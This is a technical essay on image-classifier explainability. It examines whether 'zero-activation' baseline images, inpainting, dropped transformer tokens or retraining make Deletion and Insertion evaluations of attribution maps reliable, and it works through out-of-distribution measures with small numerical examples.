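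None of the studies of texture, frequency and augmentation computed a zero-activation image. They make it plausible that training changes the image, but they don't show by how much, or whether the change would be larger than the difference between the images from two identically trained networks.

### A controlled test

To separate the causes, one would vary a single factor and keep everything else the same. A ResNet50V2 is a suitable architecture because its activations can in principle reach zero. The test could compare ordinary training with training on noisy images as follows:

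1. Train five networks with each recipe. The five differ only in their random initial weights and the order of the training images.
2. Choose ten sets of random starting phases, and run the search from each of them on all ten networks with the same magnitudes, pixel range and number of steps. This gives 100 images.
3. Feed every image to all ten networks, without crops or noise, and record the norm of the penultimate activations and all the logits.
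4. Divide each norm by the median norm that the same network produces for photographs.

The last step matters because raw norms from two networks have no common scale. The 1,000 evaluations take very little computing time, nearly all of which goes to training the networks. Every run uses the same starting phases, so a difference between two images cannot come from where the runs started.

The relative norms then fall into three groups, depending on whether an image is tested on its own network, on another network with the same recipe, or on a network with the other recipe. The numbers below are invented to show how to read the results.

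| Own network | Same recipe, different network | Other recipe | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | the recipe changes what counts as empty |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | each image is specific to one network, much like an adversarial pattern |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | the images may look different, but all the networks treat them as nearly empty |

We cannot tell these three cases apart by looking at a gallery of pictures, because the pictures could look equally varied in all of them. The second case would be the most awkward for the method, because the image would depend on chance details of training that don't affect the network's accuracy, and a retrained network would need a new baseline.

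Two controls would make the norms easier to interpret. One is the set of ten starting images before optimisation, which have the same magnitudes but random phases. If these already have a relative norm of 0.12, a value of 0.10 on another network is only a small improvement. The other is a uniform grey image, the simplest alternative.

The number of networks limits what can be concluded from the test, since ten images from one network are not independent evidence about a recipe. With three networks per recipe, the six networks can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even if the recipes had no effect, the division by recipe would show the clearest separation one time in ten. With five per recipe, there are 126 ways to divide them, and the chance falls below 1%.

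The same design works for training data, with Stylized-ImageNet in place of noisy images. Architecture is harder to isolate, because a training recipe that suits one network may suit another badly. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) is a reasonable starting point, since it compares a ViT-B/16 and a ConvNeXt-B that were both pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Both end in a layer normalisation, which removes one large difference, but their widths are 768 and 1,024, so without scales and shifts the norms of their outputs would be fixed at 27.7 and 32. To compare them fairly, one would compute the smallest and largest norm that each network's scales and shifts allow, and report where in that range each image falls.

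## Whether an image can be both empty and familiar to the network

Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove the information in the pixels it replaces without producing images too unlike the training data, or out-of-distribution (OOD). A network's output can change because an image is unfamiliar as well as because content is missing. If a baseline covers the goldfinch in a photograph and the "goldfinch" score drops, the cause may be the bird's absence or the strangeness of the new picture. Picard and colleagues conclude that common baselines meet one condition at the expense of the other, and that the zero-activation image offers a better compromise.

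### The two measures

Information removal is the fall in the logits as the baseline replaces more of the image. Picard and colleagues describe it in two ways: as a decrease in the "energy" of the logits, and as the mean logit over the dataset, where lower means better removal. If energy has its usual meaning, the sum of squares, the two versions can disagree. Take a network with two classes and no bias in its head:

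| Baseline | Logits | Mean | Sum of squares | Class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 50%, 50% |
| B | (−2, −2) | −2 | 8 | 50%, 50% |
| C | (3, −3) | 0 | 18 | 99.8%, 0.2% |

The mean ranks B as the emptiest and ties A with C, although C makes the network almost certain of a class. The sum of squares ranks A first but gives B a much worse score, although A and B lead to the same probabilities. Comparing the probabilities with those that the head's bias alone produces would avoid both problems.

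For the other condition, they use the distance from an image's penultimate activations $h(x)$ to those of the nearest training image:

$$s(x) = \min_i \lVert h(x) - h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

The 1-NN ("one nearest neighbour") score is high when no training image produced activations similar to those of the image being tested. It measures how familiar an image is to one particular network. Picard and colleagues want this because two images with very different pixels can have nearly the same activations.

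### The trade-off among common baselines

Picard and colleagues recorded both measures while computing Deletion and Insertion for more than 20,000 explanations, and again after the baseline had replaced the whole image. The common baselines that removed more information also had higher 1-NN scores. They report that the zero-activation image removed information more efficiently while staying closer to the training data. They plot this comparison but do not give the scores in the text.

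Some of this trade-off follows from the definitions. Let $w_c$ be the head's weights for class $c$. If an image lies at distance $s$ from a training image, their logits for that class can differ by at most

$$|z_c(x) - z_c(x_i)| = |w_c \cdot (h(x) - h(x_i))| \le \lVert w_c\rVert\, s$$

Suppose the nearest training image has a logit of 12 for its class and $\lVert w_c\rVert = 1.5$. An image with a logit of 0 for that class must then be at least $12/1.5 = 8$ away. An empty baseline therefore cannot be very close to a confidently classified photograph. It can be close to a training image only if the training set contains photographs that hardly activate the network.

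The inequality doesn't fully explain the trade-off, because a baseline could be far from all training images and still have high logits. Geometry partly explains why common baselines are rarely both empty and familiar, but where they fall along the trade-off is an experimental result.

### Where the Insertion score comes from

Picard and colleagues also use the 1-NN score to object to Insertion. They report that about 80% of the Insertion score comes from OOD images, while most of the Deletion score comes from images close to the training data. Because Insertion starts from pure baseline, it favors maps that quickly make the image familiar again. They think this is why Insertion's ranking of explanation methods depends less on the baseline.

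Their plot marks the steps over which the first 80% of the area under the curve accumulates, and shows the 1-NN scores at those steps. They found that these scores are high for Insertion and low for Deletion. The 80% seems to be a cut-off they chose, and they give no threshold above which an image counts as OOD.

The shape of the curves also affects which steps fall inside the cut-off. Suppose a photograph has a class logit of 10. In Deletion, the logit falls linearly to 0 as the baseline replaces the first 20% of the pixels. In Insertion, it rises linearly from 0 to 10 as the first 20% of the pixels return, then stays at 10.

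| Test | Total area | Where the first 80% of the area lies |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1 | from 0% to 11% of pixels replaced |
| Insertion | 9 | from 0% to 82% of pixels restored |

The Deletion steps involve only nearly intact photographs, while the Insertion steps range from the pure baseline to a mostly restored photograph. But the last 80% of the Insertion area lies between 28% and 100% of pixels restored, which leaves out the strangest images, so counting from that end would make Insertion look better. Weighting each step's 1-NN score by the logit at that step would avoid having to choose an end.

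The broad conclusion still seems reasonable, because a steep Deletion curve gets most of its area before the image has changed much. The same is not true of Insertion. The comparison is weaker evidence about the baselines themselves, since even a very strange filler would hardly affect an image when it covers only a few per cent of the pixels.

### The distance from zero

For an image with exactly zero activations, the 1-NN score simplifies to

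$$s = \min_i \lVert 0 - h(x_i)\rVert = \min_i \lVert h(x_i)\rVert = m$$

The score equals the smallest activation norm in the training set, $m$. Picard and colleagues call this norm a bound, which is also correct for a search that stops short of zero. If the final image has an activation norm of $\varepsilon$, its score lies between $m - \varepsilon$ and $m + \varepsilon$ by the triangle inequality.

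For example, three training images A, B and C might have activations $(3, 4)$, $(6, 8)$ and $(0, 2)$, so their norms would be 5, 10 and 2.

| New image | Activations | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | 1-NN score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-activation image | (0, 0) | 5 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary photograph | (6, 3) | 3.2 | 5 | 6.1 | 3.2 |

By this measure, the zero-activation image is more familiar than the photograph, but only because of C. Without C, the zero-activation image would score 5 and the photograph would still score 3.2.

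In a training set as large as ImageNet, the smallest norm may belong to a very unusual photograph, such as a nearly blank one. Using the $k$-th nearest neighbour instead of the first would make the score less dependent on a single image. The score at zero would then be the $k$-th smallest norm, which is 5 for $k = 2$ in the example.

Whether $m$ is small also depends on the distances we compare it with. If the activations of every training image had a norm of 30, the score at zero would be 30, but two photographs whose activations had a cosine similarity of 0.8 would be only $30\sqrt{2(1 - 0.8)} \approx 19$ apart. If most new photographs had a training neighbour this similar, zero would be further from the training data than they are. Picard and colleagues don't report $m$ or the 1-NN scores of held-out photographs, although both are easy to compute.

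When an image's activations are zero, the logits equal the head's bias and the 1-NN score equals $m$, whatever the pixels look like, so both values are known before the search begins. A photograph of a dog with a faint pattern that cancels its activations would get the same two scores as any other zero-activation image. The measures therefore show only how close the search came to zero and how that point compares with the activations of other baselines, not whether the search found a suitable picture.

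The search optimises the image for low activations, so good information removal mostly confirms that the optimiser worked. The 1-NN result is more informative because the search does not guarantee that any training photograph has a small norm. If $m$ really is lower than other baselines' scores, that is a fact about the network and its training data.

### The missing scaling step

Picard and colleagues take their score from Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. That method does something else first. It divides each image's activations by their norm, so that every image lies at distance 1 from the origin and only the direction of its activations matters:

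$$u(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert_2}$$

Dividing zero activations by their norm gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Very small activations have a direction, but it can be almost anything. The activations $(0.001, 0)$ and $(0, 0.001)$ are both practically zero, yet after scaling they become $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, as far apart as two images can be when no activation is negative. Code can avoid the division by zero by adding a tiny constant to the norm. An exact zero then stays at the origin, at a distance of 1 from every training image, and the bound $m$ is no longer informative.

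The bound makes sense only for unscaled activations, so Picard and colleagues presumably did not scale theirs. Sun and colleagues call scaling critical. They tested it on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together. They measured the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. With scaling, the share averaged 38.5%. They report that scaling improved it by 61.05%, so without scaling about 99% of unfamiliar images passed, whether the improvement is in percentage points or relative to the unscaled rate. That is slightly worse than accepting images at random, which would let 95% through.

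They attribute the failure to the activations' norms. Familiar images had larger activations, so even similar photographs could be far apart, while unfamiliar images had small activations and lay closer to everything. The ordinary photograph in the three-image example has the same problem, because its large activations put it further from its nearest neighbour than zero is.

This result comes from a different kind of training and from the 1,000th nearest neighbour, which Sun and colleagues had chosen by validation, so it does not prove that the unscaled 1-NN score fails on Picard and colleagues' ResNet50V2. But it makes a low score near zero weak evidence of familiarity, because the unscaled score went wrong in that region.

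The scaled version has limits too. On a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, which is closer to the network in question, it let through 60% to 78% of unfamiliar images from three datasets of nature and scene photographs, but only 11% from a dataset of textures. If a zero-activation image stops slightly short of zero, its activations still have a direction, and without a recognisable object it may resemble a texture more than a scene. Scoring it with scaled activations would therefore be a useful check if several random starts give similar results.

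### Small activations as a sign of unfamiliarity

Several studies have found that unfamiliar images tend to produce small activations. If this holds for the network under study, an image that produces zero activations resembles an extremely unfamiliar one.

In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trained a small network with only two penultimate activations on MNIST digits, then tested it on images from other sources, including Devanagari characters. The norm of these activations averaged 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for the other images, with standard deviations of 27.5 and 18.5, so the two groups overlapped somewhat.

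They used this tendency to train networks that reject unknown images. During training they added letters as examples of unknown content, and one of their loss functions includes the term

$$\begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert h\rVert, 0)^2 & \text{for images of known classes} \\ \lVert h\rVert^2 & \text{for unknown images} \end{cases}$$

The loss pushes the activation norm above $\xi$ for known images and towards zero for unknown images. Its term for unknown images is the same quantity that the search for a zero-activation image minimises. Dhamija and colleagues minimise it by changing the weights, while Picard and colleagues keep the weights fixed and change the image.

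| Training | Average norm, digits | Average norm, unknown images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 32.3 |
| Equal class probabilities for letters | 50.1 | 1.5 |
| Equal probabilities, and norms pushed apart | 76.8 | 2.2 |

For a head without biases, the loss for an unknown image is provably lowest only at zero activations. In networks trained with this loss, zero activations mean "none of the known classes". This supports the claim that a zero-activation image is empty and contradicts the claim that it is familiar.

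The evidence from face recognition is less clear. *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023) found that the feature norms for known and unknown people overlapped considerably in a network with ordinary training, and that the loss from Dhamija and colleagues reduced the overlap.

In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why ordinary training has this effect. They treat the signs of the weights that connect a layer to each class as a crude hidden classifier. If the activations are $(3, 2, 0)$ and the signs for "car" are $(+, +, -)$, the score for "car" is $3 + 2 - 0 = 5$. With the signs $(-, +, +)$, "bird" gets $-3 + 2 + 0 = -1$. The signs for "car" are positive exactly where the activations are, so its score equals the sum of the activations, which is one way to measure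 their norm. Park and colleagues prove that the norm approaches the hidden classifier's highest score as training brings the signs and activations into line, so a small norm then means low confidence.

The step from there to unfamiliar images assumes that the hidden classifier has little confidence in them. This is often true, but a ResNet50V2 is highly confident about some common baselines.

To find out what kind of training produces the effect, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with several kinds of labels and compared its norms for CIFAR10 with those for six unfamiliar image collections. The norms separated the training images from the unfamiliar collections whenever the network had to tell classes apart, even if the labels were random, but not when all images had the same label. They also separated new CIFAR10 images from the unfamiliar collections, but only if images with the same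 label had related content.

They also found that familiar images tend to activate fewer features than unfamiliar ones, but more strongly. The zero-activation image has all its features off, so it resembles a familiar image in how few features are active, and an unfamiliar one in its low activation strength.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on larger images. They showed sketches and artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes to a ResNet50 trained on those classes. At each layer they multiplied the activations by the next weights, without the bias, and compared the squared norm of the result with its value for training images. In the later layers, the squared norm was smaller for the sketches and renditions. They found the same with rotated digits and noisy CIFAR10 images, whether the networks used batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. Their explanation is that training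 concentrates the weights on a few directions, and that activations of unfamiliar images lie mostly outside these directions, so they shrink a little at every layer.

*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) reports that unseen images usually have lower norms, but that unrecognisable "fooling" images can still activate a network's filters. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, with larger norms for adversarial digits and for faces with impulse noise.

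Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, dispute that the pattern holds in general. They argue that the results of Park and colleagues come mostly from simple, heavily overtrained networks. In a SwinV2-B transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, they found that norms varied strongly between and within classes, so the norm alone is little help in judging whether an image is familiar.

Their main finding nevertheless counts against the unscaled 1-NN score. They studied the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations are from the average of the nearest class, allowing for how the activations usually vary. On the SwinV2-B, images whose activations had small norms looked familiar whether or not they were. Shrinking the activations of unfamiliar images made them harder to detect. Black and single-colour images often passed as familiar because they vary little in colour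 and so tend to produce small activations. Scaling all activations to norm 1 consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models.

The Mahalanobis distance and the 1-NN score are different measures, so their failures may differ in degree, but they have the same cause. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) reports a related failure in a third type of detector, which estimates how likely an image's activations are. Scaling the activations first also greatly improved this detector's ability to detect images far from the training data.

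The result for single-colour images also suggests that some of the simplest baselines, such as a plain grey image, may produce near-zero activations without any search, at least on some networks.

Another test of familiarity is whether an image's activations lie near those of unfamiliar images. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) found in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the activations of unfamiliar images concentrate around one point, and that distance from this point separates them from familiar images. The point need not be zero, but one could estimate it for a ResNet50V2 from noise and other unfamiliar images, then compare its distance from the zero-activation image with its distance from photographs. A short distance from the zero-activation image would place this baseline among the unfamiliar images despite a low 1-NN score.

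The image could still be a good stand-in for missing content without being in-distribution. Unfamiliar images are a problem because the network's output on them is hard to predict, but when the activations are zero, the output is exactly the head's bias. If many unfamiliar images also produce small activations, an output close to the bias is what the network produces when it recognises little. This argument does not apply to partly filled images.

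### An image made from the network's weights

Picard and colleagues also expect the zero-activation image to be in-distribution because the search creates it from information in the network's weights. The weights do contain information about the training data, but the search uses that information only to find which changes reduce the activations, and its objective does not reward resemblance to photographs.

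Adversarial images are a counterexample. Kang and colleagues made adversarial digits with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the weights to compute how each pixel affects the loss, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it. These digits were more OOD than the originals, by a measure based on how easily a simple classifier can tell two sets of images apart. They also cite Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's *Deep neural networks are easily fooled* (2015), on unrecognisable images that networks classify with high confidence. One way to make such images is to follow gradients through the weights, which is also how the search for zero activations works.

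The fixed Fourier magnitudes are a better reason to expect some familiarity, since they come from real photographs. But the random starting image has the same magnitudes before the search has used the weights. Comparing the 1-NN scores of the starting and finished images at several layers would show whether the search makes the image more or less familiar. The earlier layers are important because the score at the penultimate layer approaches $m$ whenever the activations approach zero, even if the image is strange.

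### No test of the rankings

Picard and colleagues introduced the zero-activation image as a baseline because the ranking of explanation methods changes with the filler. The paper does not test whether ranking the methods with this image improves the results. The image is not among the eleven baselines listed for the ranking experiments, and the paper gives no separate result for it in the experiments on the vision transformer and on Symmetric Relevance Gain. The only evidence for the new baseline is therefore the two measures.

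A filler that scores better on these measures does not necessarily produce better rankings of explanation methods. It can remove information well and have a low 1-NN score but still favour one method, for example because its texture resembles the background of many photographs.

Stability alone would be too easy a test, because agreeing to always use black would also remove the disagreement between baselines without making the rankings more accurate. A fairer test would compare how much the rankings differ across ten random starts with how much they differ across ten black, grey and noisy baselines. If they differed nearly as much across the random starts, computing the baseline from the network would not have solved the problem.

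Testing accuracy requires a case where the right explanation is known. One could add a small coloured square to each training photograph and let its colour alone determine the label. If the network classifies new photographs correctly using only the square, a correct map has to highlight the square. One could then count, for each filler, how often Deletion gives the correct map a better score than maps that highlight other parts of the image. If Picard and colleagues are right that their baseline makes evaluation more reliable, the correct map should score better most often when the filler is the zero-activation image.

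## Filling part of an image with a fixed baseline or an inpainted one

The search for a zero-activation image passes whole images through the network, but Deletion and Insertion paste pieces of the result into a photograph. If each step of Deletion replaces 1% of the pixels, the test produces 100 modified images, and all but the last mix filler with parts of the photograph. The search doesn't test how the network responds to such mixtures. Inpainting avoids this mismatch by computing the filler from the surrounding pixels, but it can restore the evidence that the test should remove.

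### When a piece of an empty image is not empty

A two-pixel image illustrates the problem. Suppose a network has one feature, $h = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$, which is positive only when the first pixel is brighter than the second, and a class logit of $4h$.

| Image | Pixels | Feature | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | (0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 0 |
| Filler | (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | 0 |
| Filler in the first pixel only | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.5 | 2 |
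| Filler in the second pixel only | (0.2, 0.7) | 0 | 0 |

The feature is inactive for both the photograph and the filler, but it activates when the filler replaces only the first pixel. A map that ranks the first pixel first therefore gets a Deletion score of 2 + 0 = 2, and the opposite map gets 0, although neither pixel held any evidence for the class.

For a mask $m$ that is 1 where the photograph remains and 0 elsewhere, a unit with weights $w$ and bias $c$ receives

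$$a = w \cdot (m \odot x) + w \cdot \big((1-m) \odot x'\big) + c$$

before its ReLU. The search controls this sum only when $m$ is zero everywhere. In the example, the filler's pixels contribute 0.7 and −0.7, which cancel in the whole image but not when only one of them is present. A zero-activation image that depends on suppressing patterns has the same weakness, because Deletion may paste in the part that activates a feature without the part that suppresses it.

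In a convolutional network, the mixing happens wherever a unit's receptive field (the pixels that can affect it) crosses the border of a patch. A 3 by 3 pixel filter touches a 16 by 16 patch at 324 positions, and at 128 of them it also covers some of the photograph. A 15 by 15 receptive field touches the patch at 900 positions and lies entirely inside it at only 4. The last layers of a ResNet50 have receptive fields larger than a 224-pixel image, so every unit there receives a mixture of patch and photograph.

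Vision transformers turn each patch of an image into a list of numbers called a token, and each attention layer replaces every token with a weighted average of all the tokens. Suppose two tokens both have the value 2 and get equal weights, so that their average is 2. Adding a filler token with the value 0 and the same weight lowers the average to 4/3, because the filler adds nothing to the sum but takes weight away from the rest of the photograph.

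The search could include mixtures by pasting pieces of the image into many photographs at every step, but the activations should then no longer be zero, since the visible part of the photograph ought to activate the network. The right target would be the activations that the visible part produces alone, and finding those is the problem that a filler was meant to solve.

Picard and colleagues acknowledge that filling a region without considering its surroundings breaks the structure of the image and makes it at least slightly out-of-distribution. Their plot of the 1-NN score at each step of Deletion apparently covers only the eleven common baselines, not the zero-activation image.

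### Replacing snow with snow

They still prefer a filler that ignores the photograph, and they explain why with an example from Ribeiro and colleagues. A classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves relies on the snow in the background, so a correct map of a husky photograph ranks the snow first. When Deletion removes the snow, an inpainting model fills the gap with more snow because that suits the scene. Later it may replace the dog with snow too, which adds evidence instead of removing it.

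The damage this does depends on what the inpainting model paints. Suppose snow covers 60% of the photograph and the dog covers the other 40%. Suppose also that the logit is ten times the fraction of the image that shows snow, so it starts at 6. The table gives the average logit during Deletion, where lower is better.

| Filler | Correct map (snow first) | Wrong map (dog first) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
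| Fixed, does not look like snow | 1.8 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Inpainting that paints snow everywhere | 6.8 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| Inpainting that restores both snow and dog | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

In the second row, the correct map scores worse than the untouched photograph's 6, so anyone who looked at this curve alone would conclude that the snow didn't matter. The comparison between the maps survives, however, because the wrong map adds snow even earlier. It fails only in the third row, where the model restores whatever Deletion removes. (No model could do this to the very end, when nothing of the photograph remains to work from.)

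The other example from Picard and colleagues is of this third kind. One attribution method selected pixels that look randomly scattered, and another selected pixels in a more structured pattern. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, filled both sets of gaps and produced pictures with the same content. Picard and colleagues call the resulting Deletion scores identical in the text, but write in the caption only that the scores would be similar, and they report no scores. The example therefore illustrates what can go wrong but not how often it does. They also leave open that someone may develop a reliable filler of this type.

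### What inpainting does better

In the two-pixel example, an inpainting program that copied the remaining neighbour would turn (0.7, 0.2) back into (0.2, 0.2), removing the false edge. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) uses a simple inpainting algorithm in its removal tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 to avoid such visual artefacts. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* reports no agreement on the best way to erase information, but describes inpainting and blurring as good candidates.

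Natural-looking fillers can also reveal evidence outside the object. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) introduced FIDO, which learns a dropout probability for each pixel and fills in the dropped pixels with a generative network. For a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, the resulting map highlighted part of the net around the fish. A competing method's map left out the net, although the net apparently mattered to the classifier.

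The results of a generative filler depend on the quality of its model. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) added inpainting to LIME, a method that hides random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the network's scores. This version was more robust than ordinary LIME on some kinds of images, apparently those that the inpainting program could fill well, and less robust on others. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argues that generative fillers regularise too strongly and proposes using knockoffs instead, which are synthetic variables that imitate the correlations among the original pixels without adding information about the class.

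Blücher and colleagues measured how much the filler matters with their random score $R$, the average probability of the original class as regions disappear in random order. For the standard ResNet50, $R$ varied far more with the filler than with other design choices:

| Design choice | Typical variation (interquartile range) |
|---|---|
| Filler | 0.188 |
| Number of regions | 0.074 |
| Network | 0.055 |
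| Shape of the regions | 0.037 |

Filling part of an image with a diffusion model's output or a piece of a training image can introduce a new class, such as a duck where there was a dog. Averaging over several fills reduces this effect, but each fill adds computation. Tracking only the original class hides the new one, because the probability of "dog" falls whether the network detects a duck or nothing.

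A more natural filler does not give a definitive ranking of explanation methods either. Switching from pieces of training images to diffusion inpainting moved Integrated Gradients from first to last of three methods when the most important regions were replaced first, and from last to first when the least important regions were replaced first.

Plain patches do not always disrupt a network, either. Blücher and colleagues also tested a ResNet50 with the same architecture but a newer training recipe that uses strong augmentation. It still confidently recognised the correct class when patches of the mean colour covered much of the image. It had apparently learned to ignore uniform patches, so the most artificial-looking filler was one of the least disruptive for this network. How natural a filled image looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how a network responds to it.

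### Leaving patches out

A vision transformer can do without a filler. After the network has turned the patches into tokens and marked each with its position, one can delete some tokens and pass on the rest, because attention works with any number of them. In the attention example, deleting the second token leaves the average at 2, whereas the filler lowered it to 1.

Jain and colleagues tested this by extending their black-square experiment to ViT-S, a small vision transformer similar in size to the ResNet-50. On 10,000 ImageNet validation images, they blacked out patches for the ResNet-50 and dropped the matching tokens for ViT-S. Both networks were trained with the same basic augmentation, random crops and flips, so augmentation cannot explain the difference between them. They removed patches in three orders (random, most salient first and least salient first), using the same order for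 both networks.

The ResNet-50's predictions soon changed, even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. ViT-S's predictions took longer to change and usually changed to a related class. They also stayed spread over all the classes, unlike the ResNet-50's.

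Dropping tokens accounts for only part of this advantage. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the patches for ViT-S too, it was more biased than with dropped tokens but still much less biased than the ResNet-50. Changing the filler helped the ResNet-50 less. The mean colour, random colours and noise gave results close to those from black. Blurring reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, and it leaked information, since the researchers could still roughly make out the class of a fully blurred photograph.

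The bias affects explanations directly. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps with eight different filler colours. For the ResNet-50, the most important regions under two colours agreed hardly more than random choices would. They then removed the top-ranked regions, much as Deletion does, to compare four maps for each network:

- the network's own LIME map
- one from a second network with the same architecture but a different random seed
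- one from the other architecture
- a random map

On the ResNet-50, all four maps changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test did not distinguish a real explanation from a random one. On ViT-S with dropped tokens, the network's own map did best, followed by the map from the other seed.

Shortened lists of tokens don't occur in ordinary training either, so dropping tokens could introduce its own bias. To check this, Jain and colleagues trained another ViT-S with half the tokens missing. It responded to missing patches much like the original, which suggests that the original could already handle them.

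The method does not work for convolutional networks, and it can only remove whole patches. Jain and colleagues drop a token if any part of its patch should be removed. If Deletion removed 1% of the pixels at random, about 92% of the patches would lose at least one pixel, so nearly the whole image would disappear in the first step. The maps therefore have to rank patches instead of pixels. The gap left by the dropped tokens can also carry information, because the positions of the remaining tokens may trace the outline of the missing object.

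### Retraining on masked images

Another way around the problem is to make the filler familiar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
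2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the modified training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images. The lower it is, the better the map.

They applied this to 18 attribution methods on ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food 101. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on each modified training set, 1,350 in total, so the test takes far more compute than Deletion.

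The clearest result came from replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore contained enough information to recognise most of the images, and most of the original network's failure came from its unfamiliarity with the modified images. However, the original network, which is the one being explained, could not use that information.

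Under ROAR, the basic methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, were no better than a random ranking. Only two ways of combining many noisy maps, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did clearly better.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the maps. This matters most when several parts of an image carry the same information. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a network that uses only one of two strongly correlated features. A correct map ranks that feature first, but a retrained network can switch to the other and stay accurate, so the correct map gets a poor score. The snow classifier would have the same problem. Without snow, a new network could learn to recognise the dog, and its high accuracy would count against the map that correctly identified the snow.

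*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) later found that ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed area. It compared two masks that contain no information about any network, using photographs of 200 bird species. Retrained networks reached an accuracy of 62.0% when scattered random pixels covering 90% of each image were removed, but only 5.3% when a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a rectangle removes the neighbours too.

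A map can therefore improve its score without becoming a better explanation. Song and colleagues blurred existing attribution maps without using the network or the images, so the blurring could not add information about how the network works. It still lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons. It did the same in 78 of 81 with ROAD, the variant of ROAR from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Some of the differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, but the direction was consistent enough that a ROAR ranking is weak evidence of faithfulness.

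Jain and colleagues instead explained and tested the same network, the ResNet-50 they had retrained on half-black images. Its own LIME map now did better than the other three. This avoids the mismatch between the explained network and the tested one, but it helps only people who can choose how to train the network, not those who need to explain one already in use.

### Missing evidence or a plausible alternative

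These methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose the snow classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 95% when the background shows snow and 5% when it does not, and Deletion hides most of the background. From what remains visible, the hidden part is snow with a probability of 90%. Averaging over plausible backgrounds gives

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

If the filler comes from random training images instead, and only 5% of them have snow in that region, the average is

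$$0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095$$

Both numbers are valid. The first is the best prediction for someone who cannot see the hidden background but can guess it from the rest of the image. The second comes from a filler that breaks the connection between the hidden and visible parts, so it measures how much the answer depended on the snow itself. Blücher and colleagues call the first kind of filler conditional and the second marginal.

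| Choice | What the test measures | Snow classifier, with the snow removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed filler, including a zero-activation image | the output with this filler in place of the evidence | the score falls, unless the filler resembles snow, as plain white might |
| Inpainting | the output with a plausible alternative | the score hardly changes, because the plausible alternative is snow |
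| Dropped patches | the output from the remaining patches alone | the score falls |
| Retraining | how well a new network can do without these pixels | accuracy may hardly change |

Testing whether a network relied on the snow requires its output without the snow. For a vision transformer, dropping the patches that contain the snow comes closest to this. For a convolutional network, the nearest substitute is a fixed filler, and comparing several fillers shows whether the result depends on the choice of filler. Inpainting suits a doctor who wants to know whether the network would have classified a scan as healthy without the lesion. The useful comparison is then with healthy tissue in the same place, because a grey square would not occur in a real lung scan.
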